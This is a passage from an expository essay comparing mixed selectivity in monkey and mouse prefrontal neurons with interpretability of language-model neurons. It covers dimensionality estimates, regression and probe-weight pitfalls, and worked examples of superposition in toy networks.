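This can happen with just two cells. If one responds to x₂ and the other to x₁x₂, neither cell's average response depends on x₁. But each condition produces a different pair of responses, so the pair determines x₁. A single weighted sum of the two responses can't recover x₁, because this is the XOR problem again. If x₁ is the type of task, it has nothing to combine with until an object appears, which fits the poor decoding early in the trial.

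### Counting dimensions

The dimensionality of a set of points is the smallest number of axes needed to locate them all. Noise makes this hard to measure, because it pushes points out of any plane they would otherwise share. The team therefore estimated how many of the 2²⁴ possible yes-or-no splits of the 24 conditions, about 16.8 million, a linear classifier could learn and then reproduce on new trials. If it can manage N splits, the estimated dimensionality is

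d = log₂N

This convention counts the classifier's threshold as a dimension, so the tetrahedron, with all 16 splits available, scores 4 and not 3.

The estimated dimensionality reached its maximum of 24 in the middle of the delay after the second object. For simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same level of noise, it stayed below 8. Counting gives a similar limit, because a variable with k values adds at most k − 1 dimensions if cells respond to it separately from the others. Task type adds one, the two object positions add three each, and the threshold adds one, for a total of 8.

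The team needed more cells than they had recorded to reach the maximum of 24 dimensions. They made the extra cells by relabelling objects, for instance by assigning a real cell's responses to A, B, C and D to trials with B, D, A and C. They checked that this procedure did not create artificial dimensions, but it assumes that unrecorded cells are as varied as the recorded ones and treat the four objects interchangeably, so the figure is partly an extrapolation. The team ruled out very specialised cells, each active in only one of the 24 conditions, as the source of the high dimensionality, because most cells responded in many conditions and the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

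The strongest evidence that the monkeys used these dimensions comes from their errors. Only the recall task produced enough errors to analyze, so the comparison used 12 conditions and 121 neurons. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, and differences in firing rate, variability or number of trials did not explain the drop. The two objects were as easy to decode on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The drop remained after subtracting the linear part of each cell's response but became negligible after subtracting the nonlinear part.

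*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar effect in mice, whose cells in retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR of two cues when the mouse chose wrongly. Both results are correlations, and lapses of attention could disturb the nonlinear responses and the choice independently. Rigotti's team suggest that variation unrelated to the task might cause the drop, since nonlinear cells should be more sensitive to it than pure ones. Fusi and colleagues mention one intervention, in which a moderate dose of amphetamine made the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity easier to separate and a higher dose made them harder to separate. But amphetamine also alters much else in the brain, so this is weak evidence about mixing in particular.

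### Mixing as a code for many readouts

The argument for mixed selectivity is that it makes new tasks easier for an animal to learn. If a linear readout of prefrontal activity can already split the conditions in every possible way, the animal can learn a new task by changing only the weights on one downstream neuron, which a simple learning rule can find. Tye and colleagues think this is most useful when the population has no detailed feedback about which task it will have to support, or when the animal must switch between many tasks. A network trained for one task, by contrast, may need only a few specific nonlinear cells.

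The number of cells needed rises quickly with the number of variables. Mixing 20 binary variables in every possible way would take 2²⁰ cells, about a million. If the variables belong to two separate tasks of ten each, 2¹¹ cells are enough, about two thousand. Tye and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain selects which variables to mix at any moment, perhaps through rhythmic activity or chemical signals. High dimensionality also makes it harder to generalise from a few examples, because a readout can rely on irrelevant differences. This scheme uses many dimensions to represent a few variables, which is the reverse of superposition.

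On this view, a list of single-cell descriptions misses most of what matters. Fusi and colleagues seem to overstate the point when they write that the activity of a mixed selectivity neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself", because they also stress that such a cell responds the same way whenever a condition recurs, and one can predict its activity by adding product terms to the regression. But a regression with every possible product term has as many coefficients as there are conditions. For a cell in the memory task, the 24 coefficients would just be its 24 average firing rates in another form.

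Whether a neuron counts as "pure" or "mixed" also depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is linearly mixed if the experimenter treats written and spoken praise as two variables, and pure if praise is a single variable. Relabeling the neuron does not change the population's dimensionality. Replacing pure cells with linearly mixed ones does not affect a linear readout either, as long as the geometry stays the same, although pure cells can use less energy.

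### Groups of specialised cells

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes how to test whether mixing is random. The researcher plots each neuron as a point in "selectivity space", which has one axis for the coefficient on each variable, and looks for clusters. Pure selectivity puts the clusters on the axes, while random mixing should give a single round cloud, like the continuum of coefficients that Mante and colleagues found. Many arrangements lie in between, including groups of cells that share a particular mixture.

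Several studies have found cells with narrower roles. One is a 2019 paper by Hirokawa and colleagues, *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some prefrontal neurons in monkeys responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers or only to the decision, while others combined them. The population represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers, and this code generalized to new pairs of numbers. Tye and colleagues describe neurons in the amygdala, a structure important for emotional learning, some of which respond selectively to good outcomes and others to bad ones.

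A population of neurons can also mix some information and encode the rest separately. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal eye fields of two macaques during three tasks. Using demixed PCA, they found two components that distinguished the tasks regardless of where the cue appeared, and another in which task and cue position interacted.

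The broadest survey, Fusi and Paninski's *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, covers more than 40 cortical regions in mice making decisions. Only a few regions, all in primary sensory areas, had distinct groups of specialised cells. Even in sensory areas, the groups depend on which variables one tests. Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) recount in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* that early studies of monkey visual cortex assigned colour and form to separate patches of cells. If the two were separated this way, cells strongly selective for colour should be weakly selective for orientation, but several later recordings showed no correlation between colour and orientation selectivity.

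Fusi and Paninski also found that the share of splits available to a linear readout was close to its maximum in every region, including those with specialised groups. So specialised cells and a flexible readout can coexist, and finding one is not evidence against the other.

### Mixing that fades with learning

Mixed selectivity can also arise without serving any purpose. A model neuron that sums several inputs and applies a nonlinearity will mix them almost unavoidably. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a network of 1,000 recurrently connected units, and 99.9% of them showed nonlinear mixing of choice and task phase. The internal connections in such a reservoir network are random, and training changes only the readout. The mere presence of mixed cells therefore doesn't show that the brain has organised them for flexibility.

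*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tracks how mixed selectivity changes during learning. Two macaques saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, and as they learned the rule, they increasingly looked away on trials that would bring no reward. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting in the first session, and grouped them by four stages of learning.

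For each neuron, they fitted coefficients for colour, shape and the product of the two, then compared the covariance of these coefficients across cells with two models. In the random model, the three coefficients vary independently and by equal amounts. In the minimal model, only the product coefficient differs from zero. In the first stage, the covariance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the random model. By the fourth, it had moved towards that of the minimal model. Colour, shape and the width of the shape, which had never mattered, became harder to decode from the population. The XOR remained just as easy to decode. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of colour, shape and width in half also fell.

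These late cells still have nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but they no longer make the population high-dimensional, because that also requires variety in what the cells respond to. If every cell responds only to x₁x₂, even with different strengths and signs, the four conditions map to two points on a line.

Collapsing the conditions makes generalisation easier. Suppose a readout is trained to separate equal from unequal signs using only trials with x₁ = +1. With the tetrahedron, the two training points are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), so the readout learns to use r₂ + r₃. That sum is zero for both conditions with x₁ = −1, so the readout performs at chance on them. If the cells respond only to x₁x₂, a readout trained on the same trials also works when x₁ = −1. Wójcik and colleagues found that this kind of transfer improved strongly for the XOR as the monkeys learned.

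In the first experiment the XOR also signalled reward, so the surviving activity could partly reflect expectation of a drink. A second experiment added pink and khaki, which followed the same rule as the first two colours, and looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. At first the cells responded mainly to whether the colour was new or familiar. Their responses then resembled random mixing for a time, before moving towards representing only the part of the rule that the colour signalled. Across cells, the correlation between the coefficients for this variable in the old and new colour pairs rose from −0.15 to 0.37. The researchers also reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys, from before and after they learned a matching task in which both kinds of correct answer earned a reward, and again found a shift towards the minimal model.

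Wójcik and colleagues have a possible explanation for the shift. They proved that responding only to the relevant variable gives the best decoding for the least total firing. Artificial networks they trained with a penalty on activity arrived at this solution, while networks without the penalty kept responding to random mixtures of variables. The evidence from the monkeys is less direct because the electrodes moved before each session and sampled different neurons, so the recordings cannot show whether individual cells lost their tuning to colour and shape.

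These findings are compatible with the 2013 result because the tasks made different demands. In the memory task, the monkeys needed to know both objects, their order and the type of test, so they could safely discard little information, whereas in the colour-shape task only the combination of colour and shape mattered. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a high-dimensional code may persist when an animal has to perform several conflicting tasks. They also point out that monkeys in other experiments often learn a task piece by piece, or work in blocks where information that is irrelevant in one block becomes relevant in a later one.

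The amount of learning therefore matters as much as the brain area when describing cells one at a time. Early in the colour-shape task, a neuron's coefficient for colour barely predicted its coefficient for shape or for the product of the two, so each cell needed its own description. Late in learning, the coefficient for the product summarised many cells fairly well, but a regression on colour and shape alone would have missed it.

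## What a tuning coefficient can and cannot identify

A regression on colour and shape misses a neuron that responds only to their combination, no matter how many trials it includes. Regression can give equally misleading results for other kinds of neuron, and more data does not fix those either. These errors are easiest to see in made-up neurons, because we can choose the response rule and calculate the coefficient exactly.

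For a single variable, least squares gives

b = cov(r, x) / var(x)

where cov(r, x) is the covariance of the neuron's activity with the variable, and var(x) is the variance of the variable. If several variables are uncorrelated with one another, each has the same coefficient in a joint regression as it has alone. Both parts of the fraction are averages over the inputs, so the coefficient depends on the experimenter's choice of inputs as well as on the neuron.

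### Products of variables

Let r = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common. The covariance of r with x₁ is the average of x₁ × x₁x₂. Since x₁² is always 1, this is the average of x₂, which is zero, so the coefficient for x₁ is zero. The coefficient for x₂ is zero for the same reason.

These zeros depend on the balanced design. Suppose x₁ is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and x₂ is +1 for English text and −1 for French. Half the nouns are plural in each language, but three quarters of the texts are English. The average of x₂ is then 0.5, so the coefficient for plural nouns is 0.5. It would be 1 in a sample of English alone and −1 in a sample of French alone, although the neuron's rule is the same in all three samples.

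The remedy is to add the product term b₃x₁x₂. The fit is then b₃ = 1, with all other coefficients zero, for any mixture in which all four combinations occur. But the single-variable coefficients still need care, because they depend on how the experimenter codes the variables. With a and b equal to 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1, the same neuron has the equation

r = 1 − 2a − 2b + 4ab

The coefficient for a is now −2, which is the effect of changing a when b is 0. Both equations predict the same activity in all four cases. So when a regression includes a product term, coefficients of 0 and −2 for a can describe the same neuron equally well, and neither means much without the other terms.

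The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of variables. A full model of k binary variables needs 2ᵏ − 1 terms besides the constant, one for each variable and each combination of variables. Four variables need 15 terms: 4 single terms, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 product of all four. Twenty variables need 1,048,575. Keeping only single terms and pairs reduces this to 210, but that model would miss a neuron that responds to x₁x₂x₃. Kobak and colleagues merged some of the eight parts of the standard decomposition even with only time, stimulus and decision as variables, because they were not interested in separating them all.

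Fitting every term also requires every combination of values to occur in the data, but some combinations don't exist in language. For example, a comma has no grammatical number, so we can't measure how a neuron responds to plural commas, however much text we collect.

### Responses that peak in the middle

Suppose a neuron's activity is r = 4 − x², and an experimenter measures it at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The measurements are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. Although x completely determines the activity, the regression slope is zero because the rise on the left cancels the fall on the right. The slope would be −2 if the experimenter tested only x = 0, 1 and 2, and +2 if they tested only x = −2, −1 and 0.

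Such peaks are common in the brain. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes the classic finding that many neurons in visual cortex respond most to edges at one preferred orientation and less to edges tilted either way. Neuroscientists describe these cells with a bell-shaped tuning curve instead of a slope.

If the experimenter doesn't know the shape in advance, the regression can estimate it. Balzani, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of neural tuning during naturalistic behavior*, model the logarithm of a neuron's firing rate as a sum of curves, one for each variable. Each curve is a weighted sum of short overlapping pieces called splines. To keep the curves from following noise, the fit adds a penalty

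λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

which is large when the curve f bends a lot. The method chooses λ separately for each variable, using an estimate of how well the model would predict data left out of the fit. A very large λ produces a straight line, so a second penalty is needed to flatten the curves of variables that have no effect.

Balzani and colleagues tested this on a simulated neuron with four real inputs. They paired each input with a decoy that correlated with it at 0.7 but had no effect on the neuron. From 30 minutes of simulated activity at 5 spikes per second, the method recovered all four curves and rejected all four decoys.

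It could do so because the model included the real inputs. It would also fail on r = x₁x₂, because no sum of single-variable curves can reproduce this product. The method allows surfaces over two variables, but Balzani and colleagues say that enforcing smoothness across many inputs is difficult. Many variables in language also have no natural order, so a smooth curve from French through German to Japanese would make no sense.

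Another option is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. As Bayones and colleagues point out, it captures any kind of dependence, not only linear dependence. If the five values of x are equally likely, the activity of the peaked neuron carries about 1.52 of the possible 2.32 bits about x. The missing 0.8 bits are the sign of x, which can't be determined from the activity.

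However, mutual information does not show the shape of the response. It is also zero between x₁x₂ and x₁ alone, so a researcher would have to measure it for pairs of variables, then triples, and so on. In a language model, it can be too sensitive. If every text produces a slightly different activation, the exact activation identifies the text and therefore everything about it, so the result depends on how coarsely the researcher groups the activations.

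### Variables missing from the regression

Now let r = x₂, and let x₁ correlate with x₂ at 0.8. Both variables are standardised, which means that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A regression on x₁ alone gives

b₁ = cov(x₂, x₁) / var(x₁) = 0.8

x₁ has no effect on the neuron, but it predicts 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The prediction would be just as accurate on new inputs from the same source, so a test on held-out data would not reveal that x₁ has no effect.

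Stevenson (2018), in *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity*, gives the general rule for linear regression. When x₂ is missing, the estimated coefficient for x₁ is, apart from noise,

b₁ + δb₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the true coefficients and δ is the slope from regressing the missing variable on the included one. The error vanishes only if the missing variable has no effect on the neuron (b₂ = 0) or has no linear relation to the included one (δ = 0). The error can also hide real tuning. With b₁ = −0.8, b₂ = 1 and δ = 0.8, the estimate is exactly zero.

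Stevenson imagines a neuron in motor cortex whose firing depends on the speed of an arm movement but not on its direction. The experimenter can randomise the direction of each reach but not its speed. If the animal reaches faster towards some targets than others, the neuron will appear to have a preferred direction.

In recordings of 81 motor cortex neurons from a macaque, average speed differed by as much as 35% between targets. Adding speed to the model shifted the preferred directions by only 3 degrees on average, but the shifts of individual neurons had a standard deviation of 32 degrees. The change in preferred direction was statistically significant for about 10% of the neurons. A measure of predictive accuracy rose only from 0.23 to 0.24. Adding a missing variable can therefore barely improve prediction and still considerably change the estimated tuning of some neurons.

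*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues) describes a neuron whose preference for large or small offers of juice seemed to reverse partway through the trial. This happened because, late in the trial, the neuron fired more when the monkey rejected an offer, and the monkey rejected small offers more often than large ones. The reversal disappeared when the researchers analyzed accepted and rejected offers separately.

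#### Joint regression

If both variables are in the regression, least squares requires

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.8

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 1

The only solution is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, which is correct. However, the estimates are less precise when the two variables are correlated. For a given amount of unexplained variation, a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.67 for ρ = 0.8 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99. If the variables always change together, no regression can separate their effects.

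Word identity and grammatical category are hard to separate, because many words belong almost exclusively to one category. A probe that seems to find "noun" in a model's activations may be recognising particular nouns. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by regressing the activations of BERT, an older text model, on many features at once. Parts of speech and other grammatical properties represented syntax, and ready-made word vectors represented the form and meaning of each word. The study then removed one set of features at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained.

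Removing the word vectors did more damage, but removing the syntactic features also made the fit worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that word identity does not fully account for the syntactic information. This seems right, but the word vectors only approximate word identity. If they omit a property of a word that correlates with its category, the regression can still attribute that property's effect to syntax. Shen and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the chosen features, and that a feature set's size and richness affect its apparent contribution.

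The deeper limit is that researchers can only control for variables they think of. A reviewer of *Insights in neuronal tuning*, a methods paper about missing variables and activity that is correlated over time, doubted that any analysis could solve this. If X and Y are correlated, a third variable may always explain the correlation.

#### Counterbalanced prompts

A researcher who controls the inputs can remove the correlation between features before fitting the regression. For example, a neuron that responds to a final *s* may look tuned to plurals. If the researcher writes equal numbers of prompts for each of four kinds of noun, like "dogs", "children", "bus" and "dog", plural and final *s* are uncorrelated, and a regression on plural alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero.

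Balancing the inputs removes only the correlations that the researcher thought of. For example, plurals without an *s* tend to be common words, so adding them could make a neuron that responds to word frequency look tuned to number. Balancing may also not be enough when the response is nonlinear. Stevenson shows that if the firing rate is the exponential of a weighted sum, a missing variable can bias the coefficients even if it is uncorrelated with the included variables. To avoid this bias, the missing variable's effect on the firing rate must also be uncorrelated with the included variables.

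Sometimes a researcher can't construct the inputs but can still compare similar cases. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activation vectors from the written-out reasoning of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They inserted each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting where in the reasoning a vector came from.

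To check whether position explained the result, they shuffled the outcomes among vectors from the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new probes scored about 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the original probes. Position therefore explains little of the result, but other variables that differ between vectors at the same position could still explain it.

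### Tuning coefficients and probe weights

A probe combines neurons to recover a variable, so its weights also depend on what else the neurons carry. Suppose

r₁ = s + d

r₂ = d

where s is the variable of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. The tuning coefficients for s are 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. The best linear decoder is r₁ − r₂, which recovers s exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. Neuron 2 gets as large a weight as neuron 1 although it carries no information about s, because it lets the decoder subtract the disturbance.

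The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), where s stands for a brain signal and d for the heartbeat. In another example from the paper, the uninformative channel has twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone correlates with the correct label at 0.83 and the uninformative channel at 0.04, but the best combination of the two reaches 0.92.

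A researcher who read probe weights as tuning would therefore mistakenly call neuron 2 an s neuron. But its tuning coefficient of zero can also mislead, because a network may need a neuron to use a variable that the neuron isn't tuned to. If a later part of the network computes r₁ − r₂, replacing neuron 2's activity with its average would badly damage the network's access to s. This is because neuron 1 alone correlates with s at only 0.45 when s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 4.

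Haufe and colleagues derive a correction that turns decoding weights into what they call an activation pattern. For one decoded variable it is

a = Σw / var(ŝ)

where w is the list of decoding weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons and ŝ is the decoder's output. In the example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), w is (1, −1) and var(ŝ) is 1. Multiplying gives a = (1, 0), which matches the tuning coefficients. For several decoded variables, the correction becomes

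A = ΣWΣŝ⁻¹

where W has one column of weights per variable and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the decoder's outputs. If the neurons are uncorrelated, the correction for a single variable only rescales each weight by the variance of its neuron. The signs and zeros of the original weights are then already correct.

Haufe and colleagues also compared weights and patterns in 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The weights of three classifiers had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, while the corrected patterns had correlations of 0.96 or more. Penalties that favour small or sparse weights improved the weights but did not fix them, because a sparse decoder can still give weight to a channel just to cancel noise.

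Probe weights and tuning coefficients differ just as much in language models. For a variable with two values, a neuron's tuning coefficient is the difference between its average activity in the two classes. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared these differences with the weights of 150 probes. The median cosine similarity between probe weights and corrected patterns was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The corrected patterns and the class differences were nearly identical, with a median of 0.99. The probe weights also changed more when the researchers trained on different questions.

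This agreement arises because, for an ordinary least-squares decoder, the corrected pattern is proportional to each neuron's covariance with the variable, which is what a separate regression for each neuron measures. The correction therefore has the same weaknesses as those regressions. If plural and final *s* are correlated, the pattern for one will include neurons that respond only to the other. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated processes.

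A probe can also read a variable accurately when that variable explains little of the variance. If r₁ = 10a and r₂ = z, where a and z are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, a probe can read z perfectly although z accounts for only 1/101 of the total variance. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports a variable that explained at most about 10% of the variance, yet a probe could read it perfectly from one layer of a transformer.

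Shen and colleagues found something similar in wav2vec2, a speech model. Their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But when they regressed the activations on speaker identity, phonetic information and acoustic measurements together, phonetic information contributed more than speaker identity. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a variable dominates a layer. A variable may also be available to the network even if it explains only a small share of the variance.

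### Rotated neurons

Two neurons with pure selectivity, r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₂, can become mixed without any change in what a linear decoder can read. Rotating their activities by 45 degrees gives

r₁′ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

r₂′ = −0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

where 0.71 is short for 1/√2. Each new neuron has sizeable coefficients for both variables. To recover x₁, a decoder that used weights (1, 0) now uses (0.71, −0.71). Every other linear decoder has a counterpart too, so accuracy is the same for any variable. The distances between conditions also stay the same. For instance, the points for (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 units apart before and after the rotation.

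Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general result that different sets of tuning curves can give a population code the same geometry, which they define as the set of distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli. The tuning curves determine these distances, but any rotation of the responses leaves the distances unchanged. In one simulation, they shifted and rotated the responses of neurons with bell-shaped tuning to orientation, which made the tuning curves look very different but kept the geometry the same. We therefore cannot tell from the geometry whether a few selective neurons distinguish the stimuli or many neurons do so together.

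The equivalence assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 in neuron 1 and 9 in neuron 2. In the pure code, a decoder can read x₁ from neuron 1 with a noise variance of 1. If the signals are mixed but each neuron keeps its own noise, the decoder needs both neurons to recover x₁, and the noise variance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. In a brain, the way neurons share variables can therefore affect how well other neurons can read them. A language model with fixed weights has no such noise, so an unrestricted linear decoder works equally well on both codes.

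A decoder with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights distinguishes (1, 0) from (0.71, −0.71), because the sums are 1 and 1.41. The penalty favours codes in which few neurons carry a variable. But finding such neurons does not show that the network uses them as units. That requires evidence from interventions or from the architecture, such as the privileged basis of MLP neurons. For the residual stream, it is usually safer to describe the geometry than individual coordinates.

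### From four variables to open text

The experiment with moving dots had four main variables, and the researchers could vary motion and colour independently. A complete model with two values per variable would need only 15 terms. But data were scarce. In the juice experiment, for example, two monkeys completed 37,589 trials over 112 sessions, about 336 per session. Experimenters also cannot return to a neuron once the electrode has moved.

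Language models remove most of these restrictions. A researcher can record every neuron on the same inputs, repeat any input exactly and go back to the same neuron years later. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million activation vectors per layer from Llama alone. If a neuron's activation depended only on four binary variables, 16 prompts, one for each combination, would be enough to find all 15 coefficients and the constant exactly.

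A researcher can also change one word and attribute the whole change in activity to the edit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated texts, but it identifies the effect of the edit rather than the effect of a concept. For example, changing "dog" to "dogs" changes the word's grammatical number, spelling and frequency at once.

Large samples do not solve the problem of missing variables. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, where the true effect is zero, a million independent inputs would give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.0006. Real tokens also provide less information than the same number of independent inputs, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, language and style. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas never trained and tested a probe on vectors from the same question.

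Open text has no agreed list of variables. Topic, language, word identity, position, sentence structure and many others could matter, and most are correlated. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they let animals behave more naturally. Balzani and colleagues note that more natural behavior increases the number of relevant variables while the experimenter loses control over how they vary. Constructed prompts restore some control, but a neuron may respond differently to artificial sentences, or may respond to something in ordinary text that the prompts leave out.

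A low R² in a brain cell could simply reflect noise. A language model has no such noise, so a low R² there is a clear sign that the description is incomplete, although it does not identify the missing variable. A high R² does not show that the regression used the right variable, because if x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.99, a regression on the wrong one still explains 98% of the variance.

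## When a network represents more features than it has neurons

A regression on a language-model neuron may leave out a great deal if the layer is in superposition, representing more features than it has neurons. The usual model of superposition gives each feature its own direction and adds the directions up:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f lists the values of d features, h lists the activities of m neurons, and d is larger than m. The matrix W has one row per neuron and one column per feature. Column w_j is the direction of feature j in the space of neuron activities. Row i contains neuron i's weights on the features. If the features are uncorrelated, these weights equal the neuron's tuning coefficients.

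Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so some of the d directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a definition that also requires a single decoder to recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. Without this condition, one could assign directions to any number of features and call them represented.

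*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of the word "tie". Its vector in a language model is a sum of several directions, and the most important ones relate to clothing and to competition records. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (*From superposition to sparse codes*, 2025) found that in an image model, the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball came close to the vector for a picture of both. These examples support the additive form of the model, but vectors can also add up in a layer with fewer features than neurons.

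### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons represent three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons' activities are then

h₁ = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

h₂ = 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃

If the features are independent and have equal variance, a regression on all three features recovers these coefficients exactly, with an R² of 1. A regression of neuron 1 on feature 2 alone also gives the right coefficient, −0.5, but explains only a sixth of the neuron's variance.

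To read a feature back, a linear decoder can project the activity onto that feature's direction. For feature 1 this gives

w₁ · h = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero, can remove this interference if the features are never negative and only one is active.

| Features (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Neurons (h₁, h₂) | Linear readouts | After the ReLU |
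|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two features are active, the ReLU readout identifies them correctly but halves their values. When all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the neurons output zero, just as they do when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

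### What trained toy networks do

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that training can make a network store extra features in overlapping directions, though the idea is older. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the features with h = Wf and rebuilt them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), the readout from the table with a learned constant b added for each feature. Training minimised the squared error, with a larger penalty for errors on features the researchers marked as important.

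In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser (zero more often), it began to store additional ones in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

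Elhage and colleagues explain this by weighing the benefit of representing another feature against the harm from interference. In the linear version, the harm always outweighs the benefit. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and a negative b can push small positive interference below zero as well. The remaining errors occur when several features are active together, which sparsity makes rare.

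They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σⱼ (ŵ_i · wⱼ)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. For two opposite directions it is 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

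Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their toy model. They had also chosen the features themselves, so they could check the directions against a known list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in such models as a hypothesis.

### How the decoder changes the answer

An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows how much recovery depends on the decoder. One neuron carries two independent features with opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The squared correlation between f₁ and h is 1/2, so the best linear readout of f₁ has an R² of 1/2 however sparse the features are.

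A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and it reads both as absent. This happens with probability p², so for each feature

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This gives 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that the neuron loses half of each feature, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it.

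Another kind of decoder searches for the simplest list of features that could have produced the activity, for example the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the triangle example, the activity (0.5, 0.87) could come from any feature values of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If features cannot be negative, the sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct answer (1, 1, 0) instead of the ReLU's (0.5, 0.5, 0). The search still fails when all three features are active, where it returns (0, 0, 0).

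The difference grows in larger layers. Suppose at most k features are active at once, and the decoder must work for every combination of k features. Shi and colleagues report that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons a single linear map needs is roughly proportional to k², while a search for sparse solutions needs only about k log(d/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the required width for the linear map and doubles it for the search. In both cases, the width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a modest layer could hold very many of them. These results assume a well-designed W, which training may not find.

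### Three different claims

Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity describe how single neurons respond, whereas superposition concerns how many features a whole layer represents and whether a decoder can recover them. The terms are easy to confuse. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites mixed selectivity as a reason to assume that brains use superposition.

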